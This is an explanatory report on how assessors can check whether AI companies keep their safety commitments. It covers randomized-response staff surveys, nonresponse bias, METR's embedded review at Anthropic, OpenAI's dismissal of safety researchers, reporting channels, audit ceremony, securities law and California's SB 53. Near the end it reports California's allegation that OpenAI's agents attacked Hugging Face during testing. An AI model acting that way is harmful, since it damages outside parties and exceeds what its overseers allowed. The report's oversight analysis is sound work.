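Some employees will not trust any promise of anonymity. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomized response as a remedy in 1965, and later researchers developed a version that uses a die.

Each employee rolls a die where nobody else can see it, then answers the question "Do you think the company would launch even if outside testers got past the safeguards?" She must answer "yes" if the die shows 1 and "no" if it shows 6, whatever she believes. On any other number she tells the truth, so nobody who sees a "yes" can be sure it was her opinion.

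The assessor can still estimate how many people doubt the company. Suppose 80 of 200 employees, or 40 percent, answer "yes". About 33 of them did so because they rolled a 1. That leaves about 47 among the roughly 133 people who answered truthfully, or 35 percent. If p is the true share of doubters, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/6 + (4/6)p, so

p = (0.40 − 1/6) ÷ (4/6) = 0.35.

The estimate is less precise because a third of the answers contain no information about anyone's opinion. The standard error, which is how far chance typically moves an estimate, is √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 200) ÷ (4/6), or about 5 percentage points. If 200 people answered a direct question honestly, it would be about 3 points. To match that precision, the assessor would need about 475 respondents.

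She may still get closer to the truth with the die. If 35 percent of staff have doubts but a third of the doubters are too frightened to admit it, a direct question will produce a figure of about 23 percent. A larger sample won't correct this, because it will contain frightened people too.

The die only partly protects employees. In this example, about 58 of the 80 people who answered "yes" are doubters, so a manager who saw one employee's "yes" could put the probability that the employee is a doubter at 73 percent, up from 35 percent. If two faces force a "yes", two force a "no" and only two call for the truth, that probability falls to 52 percent, but the standard error rises to more than 10 percentage points.

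Some employees will also break the rules. One who trusts the company may not want to say she doesn't just because she rolled a 1, and a frightened one may answer "no" whatever she rolls. If a tenth of staff always answered "no", the estimate would fall from 35 percent to about 29 percent. Employees should use their own dice, since many would reasonably distrust a dice app supplied by their employer.

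The method doesn't suit small teams. With 20 answers, the standard error is about 16 points, so the assessor would learn very little about the team that tests models. The method is most useful for asking a sensitive question across a whole company, especially if the company itself runs the survey. If staff trust an outside organization to keep their answers private, a direct question will usually be better.

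### Employees who do not answer

Missing answers can distort survey results more than dishonest ones. Suppose an assessor sends a survey to all 1,000 employees of a company, 200 answer, and 140 of those say they doubt the commitment. The headline would be that 70 percent of staff doubt it, even though 800 employees did not answer.

The true figure is 14 percent (140 out of 1,000) if none of the 800 who didn't answer are doubters, and 94 percent (940 out of 1,000) if all of them are. In general, if a share r of the staff answer and a share d of those are doubters, the true share lies between rd and rd + (1 − r). The gap between the two limits is the share who didn't answer, here 80 percentage points.

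The extremes are unlikely, but the assessor can't rule them out from the 200 answers alone. A standard error wouldn't help, because it accounts only for chance, and employees often have reasons for responding or not. People with a grievance may be eager to respond, while the most frightened doubters may delete the invitation.

BP's survey holds up well under this test. At Toledo, 71 percent of the workforce responded. If operators and operations managers both responded at that rate, then between 38 and 67 percent of all operators thought management's commitment was just slogans, compared with between 8 and 38 percent of all operations managers. The difference between the groups would disappear only if practically every operator who didn't respond rejected that view and practically every manager who didn't respond held it.

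Reaching that response rate took some effort. A video encouraged workers to take part, with statements by the head of the accident investigation agency, the president of the workers' union and Baker. Survey staff visited each refinery to answer questions, and workers could respond on paper or online.

An assessor with only 200 answers could pick 80 of the 800 employees who didn't respond at random and try hard to reach them, perhaps through someone they trust. Suppose 60 of them answer and 18 of those, or 30 percent, are doubters. The 60 represent about 600 of the 800, of whom about 180 would be doubters. Adding the 140 doubters from the original survey gives about 320. The 20 who still didn't answer represent the other 200, whose views remain unknown. The true share of doubters would therefore be between about 32 and 52 percent, a range of 20 points instead of the original 80, before allowing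 for chance in the small second sample.

### Surveys of AI researchers and workers

Researchers have surveyed people who work on AI several times, but mostly about the field as a whole. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports the views of 524 researchers who had published at leading conferences. They placed moderate trust in most Western technology companies to shape AI in the public interest, and low trust in Facebook. A strong majority wanted the field to give safety research more priority. Respondents could hold all these views without knowing whether a particular company follows its safety framework.

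The wording of a question can strongly affect how worried researchers appear. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and included an open question about what worried them most. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam concludes from the survey that they generally are not. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey from that autumn in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. These results don't necessarily conflict. Someone whose first worry is misinformation may still want development to slow down, perhaps for that reason.

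Sandle's figure also combines people who want to slow progress with people who want to stop it, which are very different demands to make of an employer. An assessor would need the exact question, the number of researchers invited and the number who answered. If only 15 percent of those invited had replied and 55 percent of them favoured slowing or stopping, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 8 to 93 percent. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked their October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers for nonresponse bias by comparing response rates across groups. This check is useful, but researchers who answered may still differ in how worried they are from those who didn't, even if the two groups are alike in every recorded way.

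Signatures are even harder to treat as a survey. The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* eventually had 1,386 signatories, but employees who disagreed with it had no way to record their disagreement.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent mentioned fear of losing equity.

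The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, although the headline mentions only safety. An engineer who once kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count towards the 82 percent. The result is also close to the 85 percent that Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin found in ordinary workplaces, so even if the 82 percent is accurate, it doesn't show that AI companies are unusually bad places to speak up.

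The figure's accuracy depends on how the agency found its respondents. "AI workers" could mean researchers at OpenAI or anyone who adds a chatbot to a shopping website, and only the researchers could say much about a safety framework. Unless the agency drew a sample from an identifiable workforce and reports how many people declined to answer, an assessor shouldn't apply the figure to any frontier company. The answers about equity are more useful, as a reminder to ask about it.

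AIWI, the nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, worked with Coventry University to design a survey much closer to what an assessor needs. The university's ethics board approved the survey, and AIWI opened it to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels people use. In June 2026, AIWI was still recruiting respondents and had not posted any results on its page.

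AIWI's design shows how hard it is to verify respondents while protecting them. To exclude outsiders, AIWI asks questions that only insiders at these companies should be able to answer, and checks for contradictory responses. It promises to collect no metadata (information about how and when someone uses the survey), but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. AIWI may mean that it records nothing that could identify anyone, but the apparent contradiction might lead a nervous employee to abandon the survey.

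Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it will not compare companies. That should make people more willing to answer, but it also means the results won't show whether OpenAI's staff are more doubtful than Anthropic's. Participants will be self-selected, and many may have heard about the survey from AIWI itself, so the results should be better evidence about why people stay silent than about how many do.

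An AI company has a list of all its employees, so it could run a much more representative survey. Anthropic polled its staff in August 2026 and published the results that October. Ninety-one percent of respondents expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. This forecast has some bearing on whether staff consider the danger real, since a model capable of such a discovery might also help design a weapon. But it doesn't show whether they expect Anthropic to keep its promises.

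Anthropic could put the questions about launches and safeguards in its next staff poll. Employees would have more reason to answer honestly if an outside organization collected the responses and Anthropic never saw individual answers. The company should also agree beforehand to publish the response rate and the results by rank. Otherwise it could publish only flattering results.

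## Using outside reviewers without creating another formality

A survey can show that many employees doubt a commitment, but somebody still has to compare their doubts with the company's records. Companies rarely publish those records, though some let an outside reviewer examine them. A capable reviewer can discover that a commitment is hollow. If a weak reviewer misses this, passing the review can make the commitment look sound, because the company seems to have nothing to hide.

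### What a reviewer needs

The company with the pathogen promise could ask a reviewer to check its latest launch and give her the outside testers' report, which describes two weeks of failed attempts to get past the safeguards. The report is accurate, but it doesn't show that managers had fixed the launch date a month earlier. To learn that, she needs internal records from before the launch, such as calendars, draft plans and messages.

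The outside reviewer also needs to interview people privately and to choose them herself. Someone on the launch team may remember that managers made the real decision in a conversation nobody wrote down, but is unlikely to say so in front of those managers. Even a dozen interviews can help her decide which records to ask for next.

The outside reviewer should choose which launches to examine. Suppose the company has launched 20 models, and managers overruled the testers on four of them. If managers pick five launches for her, they can leave out all four. If she picks five at random, she has a 72 percent chance of including at least one of the four, and with ten the chance is 96 percent. To make sure the company's list of launches is complete, she should compare it with records that managers did not prepare for her, such as computing records of which models people were using.

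Finally, she needs the right to publish. If the company can block her report, the public will see the favourable reviews and may never learn about the others. Companies have legitimate secrets, so a reasonable compromise is to let the company remove specific passages, as long as she can say that it did and whether her conclusions depended on them.

None of this helps if the reviewer can't interpret what she finds or can't risk offending the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among evaluators' needs and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says tests should also be repeatable. A second reviewer could then check the first one's results.

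### Documents, paid audits and a desk in the office

| Kind of review | What the reviewer can examine | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | A report the company wrote, sometimes in a fuller private version | Conclusions that the evidence does not support | The company decided what to include |
| Audit the company pays for | The records and sites that the contract covers | Missing approvals and skipped tests | The auditor wants the company's business next year |
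| Employee-like access | Internal tools and data, and the staff who use them | Differences between what the company publishes and what its staff know | The company can end the arrangement and may control what the reviewer publishes |

Document reviews can be critical. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought it could learn little about the overall risk from the answers, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. But METR could judge only the case Anthropic had chosen to make. The report also drew on internal evidence that it only summarized, and METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave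 that evidence out.

Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing one of its later reviews, which covered the part of the August risk report on misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and wrote that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had not changed any of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for that, but we know about it only because the company allowed the review to be published.

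Paying the auditor creates a different problem, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

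Repeating a smoke measurement is easier than rechecking whether a company would have delayed a launch, but AI companies could adopt the central fund and random assignment without any new science. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. An assessor should ask who pays each of them and who could dismiss them.

Employee-like access is the newest of the three. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company embed outside evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments, and said Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun with METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office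 space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had already rejected that comparison when Amodei made it. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if held to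 the legal standard of independence for accountants.

The point about authority is hard to answer, because Anthropic invited METR and could withdraw the invitation, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away. METR's funding is less of a worry because it comes from donations, although AI companies give METR free use of their models. The social ties could make METR's reviewers too trusting. The best evidence against that would be findings that embarrass the company, and METR published some in November.

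### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR began working at Anthropic on August 12. Over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, it held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the increase was due to AI helping with the research. The answer matters for Anthropic's safety commitments because its policy has a threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed that threshold.

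In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that calling the speed-up roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

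Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, and nothing METR published shows an intention to mislead. But Anthropic told readers which side of the early warning threshold it thought it was on without telling them how unsure it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

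Outsiders could not have found this discrepancy by reading the public report, but employees who receive the complete version could have. An assessor should ask whether any of those employees objected and what happened next.

METR estimated that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised it. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds broader and more certain than METR's finding.

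METR's caution about staff impressions is useful to anyone running a survey. In informal Slack polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. People can write code much faster and still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the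 details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

That reason is plausible, since a company that considers the race dangerous should not want to help its rivals speed up. But a company that cared only about profit would redact the same passages, so we can't infer Anthropic's motives from the redactions. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It could at least publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

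Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Data on how fast a company is progressing may, however, be more valuable to competitors.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, had argued in September for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too imprecise to verify, so reviewers should produce new evidence that other scientists can examine. She also thought this would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. If a company can't publish the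 evidence, it could let a second, unconnected reviewer read it and say whether it supports the same conclusion.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A reviewer inside a company still depends on employees to explain what she sees. They may hesitate if they don't know what they are allowed to tell her, and a dispute at OpenAI probably made many of them more reluctant.

On September 12, Sam Altman called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea". About two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Anthropic signed too. The Accord contains four commitments, including one to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which suggests that no court would enforce them. This account comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026),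 a Fortune commentary by three critics of the companies. The three say they have worked inside an AI lab and help whistleblowers, so they are advocates, but the dates are easy to check.

Two days after the signing, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. News reports, including Washenko's *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* (2026), linked the decision to an outside AI safety group. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they published a letter disputing this, OpenAI added on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns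 or speaking out.

The researchers wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond "the mandates of our jobs". Their individual accounts differ. OpenAI had invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been a contact for METR during the investigation. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told he was losing that job over how he had communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email after an IT error gave her access to it, and had reported it within minutes.

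OpenAI has not said publicly what information it meant, who received it or which rule each person broke. If Wang's account is right, her case had little in common with the other two, and one statement about all three may obscure different reasons. Korbak could also have broken a procedure while doing his job. The most useful evidence would be the written instructions he had before he spoke to METR, the messages, and whether colleagues who shared similar material kept their jobs.

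Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. That would be damning if an evaluator needed the information, but much less so if it was, say, unrelated business plans. The two-day interval is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI says it investigated first, so the matter had probably begun before Brockman signed anything.

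Safety researchers fired by OpenAI warned that the way the company talked about their dismissals could have a chilling effect (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI could reduce this effect with a written rule that lets staff answer any question from an approved reviewer and makes the reviewer responsible for keeping the answer confidential.

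### Internal reporting channels

An employee who is afraid to talk to a reviewer may still use the company's own channel for reporting problems. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* compares what seven frontier AI companies have disclosed about their channels, and finds that the channels vary widely in what they cover, how they protect people from retaliation, and how independent the investigators are.

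| Where companies differ | What an employee with doubts about a commitment should find out |
|---|---|
| Scope | Can she report that managers are ignoring the safety framework, even if they have broken no law? |
| Protection from retaliation | Does it cover an honest mistake, and quieter penalties such as a smaller bonus? |
| Independence | Will somebody other than the managers she is complaining about investigate? |

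The first question matters most for a hollow commitment, because a company may break no law when it stops taking its own promise seriously. Two companies have addressed this explicitly. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report possible breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, and to take complaints about that officer to the board. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said that any employee could use its general policy on raising concerns to report possible violations of the framework or concerns about how the company was carrying it out.

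Both promises do well on scope but less well on independence. McCandlish now holds Anthropic's post, and as a co-founder he presumably has a large financial stake in the company. Under the 2024 arrangement, an employee who thought the leadership had given up on the policy would have had to complain to a member of that leadership.

A comparison of published policies can't show how a reporting channel works in practice. BP's refineries had a confidential hotline that most of the hourly workers interviewed there had never heard of. An outside reviewer could learn more by reading a random sample of closed reports with the names removed, and checking how long each took and whether anything changed. She should also ask employees whether they know the channel exists. The law protects some people who report to the authorities instead, whatever their employer's policy says.

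### When the review becomes the ceremony

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described in *The Audit Society* (1997) how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. An auditor can't watch a surgeon operate or judge every lecture, so she checks whether the organization has a system for checking itself, with procedures, responsible people and signed records. Organizations respond by producing whatever she can check. The paperwork may then have little to do with the work, or staff may change the work to suit the paperwork, and neither makes surgery safer.

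At the company with the pathogen promise, an auditor of this kind would confirm that the outside testers had their two weeks, that somebody signed their report, and that a committee discussed it. She could confirm all of this without asking whether any result would have changed the launch date.

Safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan drew a related distinction in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019). Safety work is what people do in the name of safety, such as holding meetings, filling in risk assessments and preparing for audits. The safety of work is whether the job hurts anyone. They argued that organizations' reasons for doing safety work include showing one another that they care, satisfying outsiders and keeping their own rules in order. Only some safety work changes the conditions in which people work.

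An outside review is safety work done largely to satisfy outsiders. It affects safety when somebody changes a model, a safeguard or a launch date because of it. An assessor can look for several signs that reviews have stopped leading to such changes.

| Sign of ceremony | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Findings never change a decision | The company fixed problems before the reviewer wrote them up | Dated drafts of the findings, and what staff changed after each |
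| The review ends after the launch it covers | The reviewer started late | When managers requested the review and when they set the launch date |
| The same finding comes back every year | The repair is slow | Whether anyone has money and staff to work on it |
| The reviewer sees only material prepared for her | The original systems contain private data | Which of her requests the company refused |

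METR's criticisms of the February risk report are a chance to apply the first test. METR faulted the staff survey and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Anthropic estimated the speed-up in August. METR's review may have prompted this, or the speed-up may have become too obvious to leave out. Drafts from May and June would help show which. The next risk report will provide another test, because Anthropic can either state its uncertainty about the threshold publicly or again confine it to the private version.

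Companies could also make a review harder to ignore by committing to answer every finding by a fixed date, saying what they will change or why they disagree, and inviting the reviewer back to check. An assessor should look first at how the company answered the finding that was hardest to act on, since a company might accept ten easy ones and reject the one that would delay a launch.

The reviewers need testing as well. With the agreement of a few directors, someone could add a fictitious launch to the records, with an approval dated before the test results came in, and see whether the reviewers notice. If they miss it, their clean report on the real launches deserves much less trust.

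## What the law says about insincere safety statements and those who report them

An outside reviewer can publish her finding that managers set a launch date before the testers had finished, but she can't make the company hand over its messages or compensate anyone it misled. A court can order both if the company's safety statements were legally misleading. The legal meaning of "misleading" is narrower than the everyday one, and a company can affirm a commitment that most of its staff doubt without breaking any law.

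### Promises, opinions and puffery

American courts treat a promise as a false statement if the speaker never intended to keep it. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled against Wharf, a Hong Kong company that had sold an option to buy shares in its cable television business while secretly intending not to honour it. A company that published a safety framework in 2023 and meant to follow it did not lie by publishing it, even if it later broke it. But if its managers later decided to disregard the framework and still told investors they would follow it, that later statement was false.

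Companies also state opinions about their own conduct. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors in a share offering that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and investors sued. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2015), the justices held that an opinion is not an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong.

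A company can be liable for stating an opinion it did not sincerely hold, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015). It can also be liable if it left out important facts about what it knew or how it had looked into the matter, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand from the opinion. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb adds that a company can be liable for an untrue fact it gives in support of an opinion.

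Some statements, which lawyers call puffery, are too vague to sue over even if nobody at the company believes them. The health insurer Cigna told investors that it took legal compliance seriously, and regulators then found significant violations. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, Judge Cabranes (2019) wrote that investors cannot reasonably rely on "banal and vague corporate statements" about compliance. According to Simpson Thacher (2019), the court considered the declarations in Cigna's code of ethics textbook examples of puffery.

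The court contrasted Cigna with JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker that had lost a similar argument in 2014. JinkoSolar had told investors about its pollution control equipment and round-the-clock environmental teams. The investors alleged that these were failing to prevent serious pollution at the time.

Suppose the company with the pathogen promise put one of these sentences in a document for investors:

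- "We are deeply committed to developing AI safely."
- "We believe our safeguards are effective, and we release no model until outside testers have spent two weeks trying to get past them and failed."

A court would probably dismiss a claim based only on the first sentence. The second sentence includes a factual statement that investors could check. If the company had already released a model after ten days of testing, that statement would be false whatever the managers believed. The second sentence also gives an opinion about the safeguards, which could mislead investors if the managers didn't hold it or had left out test results that undercut it.

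Judges can disagree about where to draw this line. Pomerantz's *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud* describes a later case in which a judge let investors sue the jewellery company Signet over statements about protection from harassment in its codes of conduct and ethics. Pomerantz represents investors, so it has an interest in reading Singh narrowly, but the Signet decision shows that a code of ethics isn't automatically puffery.

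### Whose doubt counts

When investors claim that a company did not believe its own opinion, courts look mainly at the people who made or approved the statement, so an engineer's doubts are not automatically treated as the company's. In Omnicare, the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes a practice is lawful. The company need not disclose that one junior lawyer had doubts if six of his senior colleagues approved the practice, even if he turns out to be right.

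If the company's other experts disagree with the biologist who thinks two weeks of testing prove very little, she is in much the same position as that junior lawyer. Her doubt would matter more if she ran the testing program, most of her team shared it, and she had sent the executives a memo with supporting results. The executives could then hardly tell investors that they believed the safeguards were effective without mentioning the memo.

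A staff survey could have the same effect. If executives read that 16 of their 20 testers expect the company to ignore a bad result, they have information that investors might want. Company lawyers may therefore advise against running a survey. An assessor who finds that a company has never surveyed its staff about a commitment should ask whether anyone proposed a survey and who objected.

After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing assured the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an internal review had already found that MCAS, the software involved in the crash, posed a continuing safety problem. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive $1 million over the statement, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC relied on a formal internal conclusion,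 which is much stronger evidence of what a company knew than employees' jokes.

### Anthropic's filings

These rules now matter for Anthropic, whose safety policy is part of its public identity, because its shares began trading in November 2026. To register the shares, it filed a registration statement called an S-1. Robbins Geller notes in *The Supreme Court rules on securities issuers' liability* that a company is strictly liable for a misleading registration statement, so investors need not prove it intended to deceive them. They generally do have to prove intent or recklessness when the misleading statement is in a blog post or an interview.

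Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The filing's section on risks runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). An investor who had read that section would struggle to argue that Anthropic had presented AI as harmless.

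Listing risks does not protect a company that describes a risk as merely possible after it has happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its data when it already knew that a firm had done so. By the same reasoning, a company that warned it "may not always follow" its safety framework could mislead investors if its managers had already decided to ignore the framework.

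In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the filing understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. By his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators by itself but will slow down further only if the whole industry does. If he is right, an assessor can usefully compare the filing with Anthropic's public statements to find promises made to the public but not to shareholders. A difference would not prove insincerity, since the filing and the public statements have different purposes, but the company should be able to explain it.

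Before Anthropic's filing appeared, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* raised the question of how the lawyers would word the risk that AI might end civilization. Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of human extinction exceeds 10 percent would probably not make the filing misleading, because it is one employee's forecast and he had published it, so investors could take it into account.

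Securities law also protects only investors. They can recover losses if the truth about a hollow commitment lowers the share price, but someone harmed by a model would have to sue under a different law. Until the truth comes out, a hollow commitment may make shareholders richer, because the company saves the cost of keeping it.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies more directly to safety frameworks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

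Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that the company's models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the company's internal use of its own models. If the company changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and the steps it took to follow the framework.

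SB 53 bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage that risk, or whether they follow their frameworks. A company is exempt if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable to believe in the situation, and both conditions must be met. A manager who sincerely trusts the testing program because he has never asked about it may have acted in good faith, but a court could find his confidence unreasonable.

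In one version of the pathogen example, the outside testers get their two weeks and fail to get past the safeguards, but management would have launched regardless of the results. The company has done what its framework required, so it probably hasn't broken the duty to comply. But if it announces that the launch depended on the test results, that announcement is false, and the ban could apply even though the conduct was lawful. The attorney general would still need evidence of what managers intended.

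Anthropic's August risk report shows how hard a real case could be to decide. A critic could call the public version misleading because only the private version disclosed that AI might already have doubled the speed of the company's research. Anthropic could answer that the public version matched its central estimate and that the company let METR read and discuss the private one, which is good evidence of good faith.

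Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Mowshowitz's account, or about $1 million every eight minutes, so bad publicity would probably worry the company more than the penalty.

Earlier versions of the bill were stronger. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier version also required yearly independent audits from 2030. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that without these audits, the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, tips and the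 attorney general's suspicions. The group was campaigning against making the law a national standard, but the enacted text supports its point about audits.

### Complaints and lawsuits in 2026

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. They disagreed largely about wording. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyberattack capability, and the group thought that rating was enough to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI thought the model also had to be able to work autonomously for long periods. The group could not sue for a penalty itself,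 and no SB 53 penalty had become public by early December.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over an attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents. The heading of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General), the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

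The unfair competition law suits this allegation of policy–practice decoupling well because the state only has to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and wants a judge to order it to change them.

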